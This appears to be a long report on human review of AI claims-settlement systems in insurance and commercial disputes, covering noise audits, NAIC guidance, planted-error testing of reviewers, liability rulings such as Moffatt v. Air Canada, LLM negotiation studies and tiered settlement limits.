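The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues called unwanted variation of this kind "noise". A company can measure it with a noise audit, in which several people value the same files without consulting each other. The spread of their answers indicates how much a settlement depends on who receives the file. The audit does not show whose answer is right, and a department whose staff all make the same mistake would have very little noise.

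Noise is likely to be greatest where the answer is an opinion. The experts who tested *InsClaimBench* got about 96% of the sums right, but they had tidy files and explicit calculation rules. People can disagree much more about the price of second-hand shelving or the compensation for a painful shoulder.

A company that treats the senior reviewer's figure as the truth can make its settlements less accurate. Suppose the system's valuations are typically off by 10% and the reviewer's by 15%, and neither is consistently too high or too low. If she always replaces the system's figure with her own, the typical error rises from 10% to 15%. If she averages the two, it falls to about 9%, provided that her errors are unrelated to the system's, which they won't be if she sees its figure before choosing hers.

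Averaging makes sense only for differences of opinion. If the system has misread an exclusion, averaging its figure with the correct one still gives a wrong figure. The supervisor has to find out why the figures differ before she decides what to do. With errors of the size above, the two figures would differ by more than 20% in about a quarter of files even if there were no misreadings, so a rule that treated every gap of that size as a mistake would waste a lot of her time.

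### What American regulators may ask

The NAIC, the state insurance regulators' joint body, has been drafting questions about AI for the officials who examine insurers. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* is optional for regulators, and its questions about an insurer's programme of controls are not meant to add requirements for that programme. Twelve states have tried the questions since March 2026. Coverager reports that some included them in planned examinations, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire.

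Version 5.0, which the NAIC published for comment in August 2026, includes questions about systems that directly affect consumers. An insurer should explain whether there is a "human in the loop", whether the system handles high volumes, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. Cigna could have answered yes to the question about a human, but it would have found the questions about volume and errors much harder to answer.

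The guidance in version 7.0 is more specific about human review. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), it asks regulators to consider whether:

- the reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether overrides actually happen and the insurer documents them;
- the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate how well the AI tool performs;
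- the review process supports effective oversight, and the insurer can demonstrate this with measures such as override and escalation rates.

State Farm's handlers in Washington would have had trouble meeting the test of authority. To meet the test of experience, a reviewer needs more than knowledge of claims. A supervisor with 20 years in property insurance may not know that the system often misreads one exclusion, so the insurer should give her the system's latest results for each type of claim.

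Examiners can also ask for documents to support an insurer's answers. Logs may show 50 approvals in 10 seconds even when the written procedure calls for careful review.

Version 7.0 may have a gap, because it lets regulators leave out some predictive models, including rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the grounds that rate filings already provide enough oversight. In rate filings, insurers explain how they set prices, but they would not normally explain how they refuse claims. PxDx matched claims against a list, so a regulator who applied the exclusion broadly could miss a similar system. However, the exclusion is discretionary, and under the draft the type of model is only one factor in deciding whether to look further.

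The NAIC working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the association's meeting in Texas on 14–17 November 2026. Legal 500's article, dated 18 November, still describes it as a draft. An insurer should check whether and in what form the NAIC adopted it before basing a procedure on its wording.

### Reviewing one file

The shoe shop's claim can illustrate a review that would meet these tests. Suppose the AI system accepts $16,000 for the stock and $10,200 for the floor and shelving, subtracts the $1,000 deductible, and recommends paying $25,200. The claim then goes to the supervisor.

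The senior reviewer's file should contain the policy in force when the pipe burst, the owner's account and the amount claimed, the plumber's report, the photographs, the stock records, the invoices and a list of payments to date. She needs the original documents because an AI summary that left out the plumber's findings could mislead her as easily as a wrong figure. The software should also flag anything missing. Former Cigna doctors complained that claims marked for refusal lacked even basic information about the patient.

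The software should at first hide the AI's recommendation and the reserve, which would reveal the recommendation if the system had set it. The supervisor reads the evidence, decides whether the policy covers the loss, and enters her own figure and the clauses she relied on. She reads that the policy covers stock at cost, finds a cost of $11,000 in the stock records, and enters $20,200. The software saves her answer so that she cannot change it unnoticed, and only then shows her the AI's figure of $25,200.

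She now has to explain a $5,000 difference. It matches the gap between the shop price of the shoes and their cost, so she soon finds the clause that the system misread. If she had seen $25,200 first, next to a neat summary and a price list, she might have checked the addition and approved it.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| Her own assessment | The policy, the claim, the original evidence and past payments | Whether the policy covers the loss, which clauses apply, and a sum |
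| Comparison | The AI's sum and each step of its calculation | The cause of any difference |
| Decision | Everything above | The final sum and her reason |

When the system would refuse a claim, the reviewer likewise needs to write down whether she would pay it, and why, before she sees the system's decision. Florida's failed bill would have required a similar independent analysis.

If a handler has already valued the claim, the supervisor should not see his figure until she has entered her own. Some influences will remain, since she has to know what the owner asked for. Her figure does not have to be exact. For a badly burned house, a range of $180,000 to $210,000 and a list of the main items would be enough for her to flag a recommendation of $90,000 as too low.

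The recorded reason should name the fact or clause that decided the matter, such as "policy pays stock at cost; stock records show $11,000". The reviewer should write it herself, since a paragraph the AI drafted would only repeat the AI's explanation. She should also give a reason when she agrees. If only disagreement requires extra typing, a busy reviewer has a small incentive, 60 times a day, to agree. A written reason also helps other people find mistakes. Van Terheyden could see the flaw in Cigna's second refusal because Cigna stated its reason in the letter.

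The record should also identify the version of the model. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* says an insurer should be able to establish what information the system and the reviewer each had. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight adds that the insurer should preserve the data and rules as they stood at the time of the decision, because both may have changed by the time someone challenges it months later. She was writing for CureIS Healthcare, a vendor in this field, but the advice is sound, and an insurer that has to correct old claims will need the same records.

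### Time for each file

A reviewer who handles 60 files in a 7.5-hour day has 7.5 minutes for each, even with no breaks or phone calls. That may be enough for a dentist's bill. If the shoe shop's file takes half an hour to read properly, a reviewer can do 15 like it in a day, and 60 would need four reviewers. The insurer should time some careful reviews before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

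Average review time can mislead. A reviewer might spend two minutes on each of 55 simple files and 68 minutes on each of five difficult ones, which also averages 7.5 minutes and could be a good use of the day. The insurer should look at how long reviewers spend on comparable files and whether they open the documents that matter. A strict minimum time is easy to defeat, because a file left open during lunch looks the same in the log as one read for an hour.

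Reviewing Cigna's 300,000 refusals at 7.5 minutes each would have taken 37,500 hours, the full working time of about 125 doctors for two months. Alan Muney, who led the creation of PxDx, said manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors, and he was surely right. But Cigna could have avoided unread refusals more cheaply by continuing to pay the small bills.

### What an override rate means

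The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change. A rate near zero may mean that the system is almost always right or that the reviewers have stopped looking. If reviewers never change a correct recommendation,

override rate = the system's error rate × the share of errors that reviewers catch.

A 1% override rate could come from a system that is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer who catches every error, or from a system that is wrong 20% of the time and a reviewer who catches one error in 20.

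Planted files can distinguish these cases. The insurer takes old claims whose correct answers it knows, attaches wrong recommendations, and mixes them in with the reviewer's normal work. The share of planted errors she catches is an estimate of her catch rate on real ones. Suppose that she reviews 2,000 real files and overrides 20 of them, and that the insurer has also planted 50 errors:

| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | Estimated real errors in 2,000 files | Estimated real errors missed |
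|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 22 | 2 |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 100 | 80 |
| 2 of 50 | 4% | 500 | 480 |

The override rate is 1% in every row. The estimated number of real errors is rough, because a reviewer who catches 10 of 50 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 10% to 34%, which puts the number of real errors between about 60 and 200. The estimate is still precise enough to distinguish her from a colleague who catches 45.

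The method also works when nobody overrides anything. If a reviewer catches 45 of the 50 planted errors but finds nothing to change in 2,000 real files, the system's error rate is probably below 0.2%. If she catches none of the planted errors, her approval of the real files is no evidence that they were correct.

A high override rate is as ambiguous as a low one, since reviewers may be changing correct sums. The insurer should therefore also plant some files with correct recommendations and count how many the reviewers change. It should not set a target for overrides, because reviewers who have to change 5% of recommendations will change 5% whether or not that many are wrong.

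### Building the planted files

Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the mistakes the insurer has found in its random samples. An extra zero on a payment is easy to spot, so a reviewer who catches it may still miss a misread exclusion. Useful examples include stock valued at the wrong price, a forged invoice, a low payment on a valid claim and a wrongful refusal.

The insurer should calculate separate catch rates for overpayments and underpayments, because an overall rate can look tolerable even when a reviewer protects the insurer's money much better than the claimants'. For example, a reviewer who catches 23 of 25 planted overpayments but only 9 of 25 planted underpayments has an overall catch rate of 64%.

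Ordinary code should stop a planted file from triggering a payment or a letter. The insurer should tell reviewers that it uses planted files, without identifying them, and reveal the answer soon after each decision so that reviewers can learn from it. The files need to look current, because staff will quickly recognise a claim with last year's dates. Even realistic files may overstate the catch rate if planted errors are much more common than real ones, because reviewers who often encounter errors tend to stay alert.

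When a reviewer does badly, the insurer should look at her workload and the information in her files before blaming her. If most of her colleagues miss the same planted error, the screen or the training is probably at fault. A lower catch rate also changes the threshold calculated earlier, so the results should go to whoever sets the limit.

Planted files work less well for the most senior people, because they see few claims. A manager who reviews 50 large settlements a year might receive five planted ones. Even if she catches all five, her true catch rate could be as low as 55%. Planting 50 files would double her workload and, at $600 a review, cost $30,000. The insurer can instead pool the results of several managers, or have a second manager value a few real claims without seeing the first manager's figure. If the two valuations differ widely, the managers can compare their reasons before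 the insurer makes an offer.

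## Letting AI agree commercial claims

An insurance policy usually sets out what the insurer will pay for and how to calculate the amount. Many claims between companies, or between a company and its customers, have no such terms. A hotel that opens a week late because its ovens did not arrive can show that the supplier broke its promise, but the contract may not set a value for the lost week, so the two sides bargain over it. A company that lets an AI system take part in the bargaining has to decide what the system may offer and concede, as well as what it may pay.

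### What fixes the sum

Some commercial claims have a formula that sets the amount owed. A shop that refunds a faulty kettle owes its price. Building contracts often set a fixed payment for each day of delay. The CMR convention, which covers most lorry journeys between European countries, usually caps the carrier's liability for ruined goods at 8.33 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies) per kilogram. A carrier that destroys a 300-kilogram pallet therefore usually owes at most about 2,500 units for the goods, even if they were worth more. Software can do this arithmetic, and the case for letting it pay these claims is much the same as for small insurance claims.

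The claim over the late ovens is harder to settle. The hotel will estimate its lost bookings generously, and the supplier will doubt the estimate. The supplier may also pay more than it thinks it owes to keep a customer that buys from it every year. Both sides could accept a range of sums, and there is no reference answer like those *InsClaimBench* used, so the error rate in the threshold formula is harder to measure.

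A concession can also affect other contracts. If a supplier uses the same terms with 300 customers and agrees with one that "prompt delivery" means within five days, it will have trouble convincing the other 299 that it means within twenty. Repeated concessions to a single customer matter too. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of American states' sales law, how the parties have repeatedly carried out a contract helps to decide what it means and can show that one of them has given up a right. Suppose a system refunds a customer's delivery charge after every late delivery because $40 is too little to dispute. After a year, the customer can argue that the supplier owes the refund.

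### A warranty model that stops before the money

Car warranty claims fall between the kettle and the ovens, because the warranty lists the parts it covers but the cost depends on what is wrong with the car. The warranty study by Mo and colleagues used about 2.0 million of these claims from PCMI, a software company that employs one of the four researchers. Each claim included a technician's notes on the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault and the repair.

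The researchers took a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained a small set of added parameters on these notes. The model had to describe the repair, given the complaint and the cause. Human evaluators compared its answers with the technicians' notes in 200 cases, and counted an answer as correct if it had no major errors and at most minor omissions. The model was correct in 81.5% of cases, and in 92.0% of those where the technician's note was clear.

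Models without this training scored between 56.0% and 64.4%, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers scored only usable answers. The untrained DeepSeek model gave usable answers in 8% of cases, so its score is based on about 16 answers. A Qwen model of similar size is a better comparison because it gave usable answers in 97.5% of cases and got 62.1% of those right.

The 81.5% does not measure how often claims would be settled correctly. The model starts from the technician's diagnosis, so if a garage invents a fault, the model will probably recommend the matching repair. Someone still has to decide whether the diagnosis is true, whether the warranty covers the part, and what the labour and parts should cost. A "minor omission" in the text could also be a $900 component. Mo and colleagues list estimating labour and parts as future work.

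### When the company is bound

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for what its AI system tells people is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

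Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

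The ruling is narrower than people often suggest. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone misleading information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. He did not decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. A small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts, and Air Canada argued its case badly, relying on contract terms that it never produced. In *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

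Moffatt recovered money because Moffatt had relied on the answer when buying tickets. A customer who accepts a settlement offer need not have spent anything, because acceptance alone binds the company. American law has long let software make binding contracts. In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws produced a model law for the states to adopt, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. Under its section 14, a company's "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, can form a contract with an individual or another program. A contract between two programs can stand "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" its terms. Almost every state has adopted the act, and the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* has the same wording.

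The drafters' comments describe the program as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. The act gives individuals more protection from mistakes than it gives companies. A customer who types $900 instead of $9,000 can sometimes withdraw if the company's program gave her no chance to correct the slip, provided she reports it promptly and has not used what she received. A company whose own program makes the error has no such right, and must rely on its contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

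### A limit the other side does not know about

The act does not settle what happens when a system exceeds a limit that its owner set privately. For employees, the law of apparent authority covers this situation. An employee's unauthorized agreement binds the company if the company's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that he had permission. Suppose a supplier gives an employee the title "claims manager" and sends him to negotiate, but privately limits him to $10,000. If he agrees to pay a customer $20,000, the supplier can discipline him, but it probably owes the full amount because the customer had no way to know about the limit.

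A program may not be an "agent" in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. A court might therefore ask whether a reasonable customer would have taken the message as the company's own offer. The result is likely to be the same, because a company that puts a system on its claims page and lets it discuss sums invites customers to believe what it writes. Courts have decided few such cases involving current AI, so this is a prediction, but a company would be unwise to rely on a different outcome.

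Telling the other side about the limit only partly protects the company. In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), a customer knew that the bank's manager in Manchester could not approve its finance himself. The manager then sent a letter offering the finance, as if head office had approved it. The English Court of Appeal held the bank to the offer, because a manager in his position had apparent authority to tell customers that head office had given its approval. By the same reasoning, a company could publish its AI system's $2,000 limit and still be bound by a $20,000 settlement if the system falsely wrote that a director had agreed to it.

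A company may escape an absurd offer it made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake, but this can be hard to prove when software acts on both sides. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that doing so broke its contract with the trader who had gained. To decide whether the trader's side had known of a mistake, the judges looked at what his programmer knew when writing the software, long before the fault.

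An internal limit on what an AI system may settle gives a company little protection against someone who does not know about it. The company has to check the terms before the system makes or accepts an offer, because if it blocks only the payment, it still owes the money, and perhaps interest and legal costs. Ordinary code should hold back any message that contains a sum or a promise until it has compared the terms with the limit. The company can also state at the start of each conversation that no settlement binds it until a named manager has signed, and require that signature through a channel the AI system cannot use.

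### AI agents that bargain

A system that makes offers also has to judge whether they are good. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. One model played a seller whose goods cost $30 a unit to make, and another played a buyer who could resell them for $60 a unit. Only the buyer knew whether to expect about 80 customers or about 40, and even the buyer did not know the exact number. The two had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and the researchers told both to reject any deal that would lose them money.

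In the main test, each model bargained with a copy of itself. Nearly all the negotiations (98.9%) ended in agreement, but for the three weakest models, 19.2% of cases ended in a deal that one side should have expected to lose money on. The figure was 0.6% for the middle three and zero for the top three. Most of the bad deals came from GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), the only two models in the test that do not reason at length before answering. They were also the oldest, so the test cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

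The best models agreed to no loss-making deals when they negotiated against themselves. But when Liang and Xu paired the top models from different companies, Qwen3-Max agreed to a loss-making deal 3 times in 480 as the seller. That is rare, but a company that tests its system only against itself could miss it.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Each buyer had a budget, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost, and each seller was told not to sell below cost. Buyers broke their budgets in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, depending on the model, and sellers sold below cost in 0.31% to 7.91%. Qwen2.5-7B was worst at both. Buyers never broke a budget at or above the retail price, so the failures came when the model should have refused the deal.

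GPT-4o-mini had the best record for keeping to a budget in Zhu and colleagues' test, but the worst record for loss-making deals in Liang and Xu's. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues gave the buyer its limit as a number, while Liang and Xu's buyer had to work out what an uncertain purchase was worth. In Liang and Xu's main test, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn in 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, and the seller charged less than its costs in the other 29. A company settling a claim is in the buyer's position, since it pays a definite sum to be rid of an uncertain risk. Code can keep the system's payments under $2,000, but a payment below that limit may still be too high if the claim was worth only $300.

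A generous limit may even make the system bargain less. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with large budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was within budget, and that average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Part of that gap arises because a buyer with less than the retail price can complete a deal only at a discount. The transcripts are better evidence, because they show some buyers revealing a large budget early despite instructions to avoid this, the seller raising its price towards that figure, and the buyer paying more than the retail price. A company should therefore keep its settlement limit out of the negotiating system's instructions and put it only in the separate program that checks offers.

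Other instructions also changed how the two sides split the gain. Liang and Xu told the models how much delay would hurt each side. Buyers received 70.9% of the joint gain when delay hurt the seller most and 40.2% when it hurt the buyer most. The researchers report that this setting accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the split, but all the factors they analysed together explained only about 15% of the total variation. The split also depended on the choice of model. The buyer received 35.2% when GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, and 52.3% when the models swapped roles. These were sales of goods between programs, and a dispute with an angry customer may go differently. Still, an instruction to "close claims quickly" could plausibly cost a company money on every claim, even if the AI never exceeded its limit.

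In four contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment, GPT-4o-mini entered a price per unit where the total payment belonged. An error like this can defeat a check on offers. A settlement of $45 a unit on 600 damaged units costs $27,000, but software that reads only the payment field would treat the settlement as $45 and let it through. The checking program has to calculate the total from the quantity and price, and hold any message whose wording does not match the figures. Liang and Xu deliberately left human sign-off out of their test, so it does not show how many of these errors a reviewer would catch.

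### Limits written into public rules

Governments publish their limits more often than companies do. Under 28 U.S.C. 2672, a US federal agency can settle a claim for injury or damage caused by an employee's negligence, for example when a government van hits a parked car. Settlements above $25,000 need prior written approval from the Attorney General or someone the Attorney General has chosen. The Attorney General can also delegate a higher limit to an agency. Once the claimant accepts, the settlement is final and releases the government and the employee from the claim.

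The Justice Department's regulations also require an agency to consult the department, whatever the sum, if a claim raises a new point of law or a question of policy, or if settling it would in practice decide a related claim that may exceed the agency's limit. An agency may therefore have to consult the department about a $3,000 payment if 50 larger claims depend on the same answer.

| Who decides | Limit on the sum | What can send a smaller settlement higher |
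|---|---|---|
| US federal agency, claims for negligence | $25,000, unless the Attorney General delegates more | A new point of law, a question of policy, or an effect on a larger related claim |
| Assistant Attorney General, claims against the government | $4 million | An effect on other claims that together exceed the limit |
| Assistant Attorney General, claims by the government | Giving up $10 million or 15% of the original claim, whichever is greater | The same |
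| City of Chicago's lawyers | $100,000, above which the city council must approve | |

The third row covers money the government gives up when it settles a claim, which a limit on payments would miss. If the government is owed $30 million and settles for $12 million, it pays nothing but gives up $18 million. A company needs the same kind of rule for unpaid invoices, because it loses money without making a payment when an AI system cancels a customer's debt to end a dispute.

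These limits also bind people who don't know about them. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a local committee told wheat farmers in Idaho that a government insurer would cover their whole crop, although a regulation excluded most of it. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay, because anyone who deals with it takes the risk that its representative lacks authority. A federal agency whose AI system offered $40,000 without approval could probably rely on this ruling, but a private company could not.

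### One dispute and its other terms

Suppose the oven supplier has the following table. (The supplier and all its figures are invented.)

| Settlement | Who may agree to it |
|---|---|
| Up to $2,000 in money, on the standard release | AI system |
| Up to $25,000 in money, on the standard release | Claims handler |
| Up to $100,000 | Finance director |
| Above $100,000 | Chief executive |
| Any other term, whatever the sum | Legal director as well |

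A hotel chain received 40 ovens twelve days late and claims $38,000. The supplier's handler thinks the claim is worth about $18,000. The chain then writes to the AI system, offering to settle for $1,900 in cash if the supplier also cancels an unpaid invoice, takes 5% off next year's orders, admits fault for the delay and keeps the settlement confidential. If the table had limited only the cash payment, the system could have accepted at once.

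| Term | What a payment limit counts | What it may cost the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Cancelled invoice | $0 | $16,000 |
| 5% off next year's orders, expected to be $1.2 million | $0 | $60,000 |
| Admission of fault | $0 | Easier claims by 30 other customers |
| Confidentiality | $0 | Perhaps its own claim against a parts maker |

The first three terms come to $77,900, which puts the settlement at the finance director's approval level. The discount has no ceiling, so it would cost $120,000 if the chain ordered twice as much. Its effective cost would be lower if it brought in orders that the supplier would not otherwise have won, but the sales department should judge that, not a claims system. The supplier should also check whether it has promised any other customer its lowest price.

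The cost of the admission is harder to estimate. Thirty other customers waited for ovens because of the same missing part. If each has a claim worth $15,000, the supplier faces $450,000 in total, though some of them would claim and win even without the admission, so it accounts for only part of that sum. American courts generally do not let people use settlement talks to prove a disputed claim, but that protection may not cover an apology sent before any dispute exists, which is when an AI system tends to write one. In Moffatt's case, an Air Canada employee had conceded by email that the chatbot used "misleading words", and the phrase appears in the tribunal's decision. The supplier can have its lawyers write a few apologies that express regret for the delay without explaining it, and let the system choose among them.

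Agreeing to confidentiality could make it harder for the supplier to recover what it pays the hotel chain. The ovens were late because a thermostat maker was late, and the supplier wants that firm to reimburse it. To claim the money, the supplier will have to show what it paid the chain. The confidentiality clause therefore needs exceptions for courts, regulators, auditors, insurers and anyone from whom the supplier may recover the money. A system that copies the chain's wording into an acceptance would leave these exceptions out.

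Under the supplier's actual table, the software holds the reply and passes it to the handler because the offer contains terms other than money. He proposes to cancel the $16,000 invoice and pay $2,000, with no discount or admission, and with the exceptions added to the confidentiality clause. The total of $18,000 is within his own limit, but the clause is not standard, so the legal director approves it before the handler sends anything. If the chain accepts, the supplier will pay $100 more in cash than the chain first asked for, but the whole settlement will cost the supplier $59,900 less.
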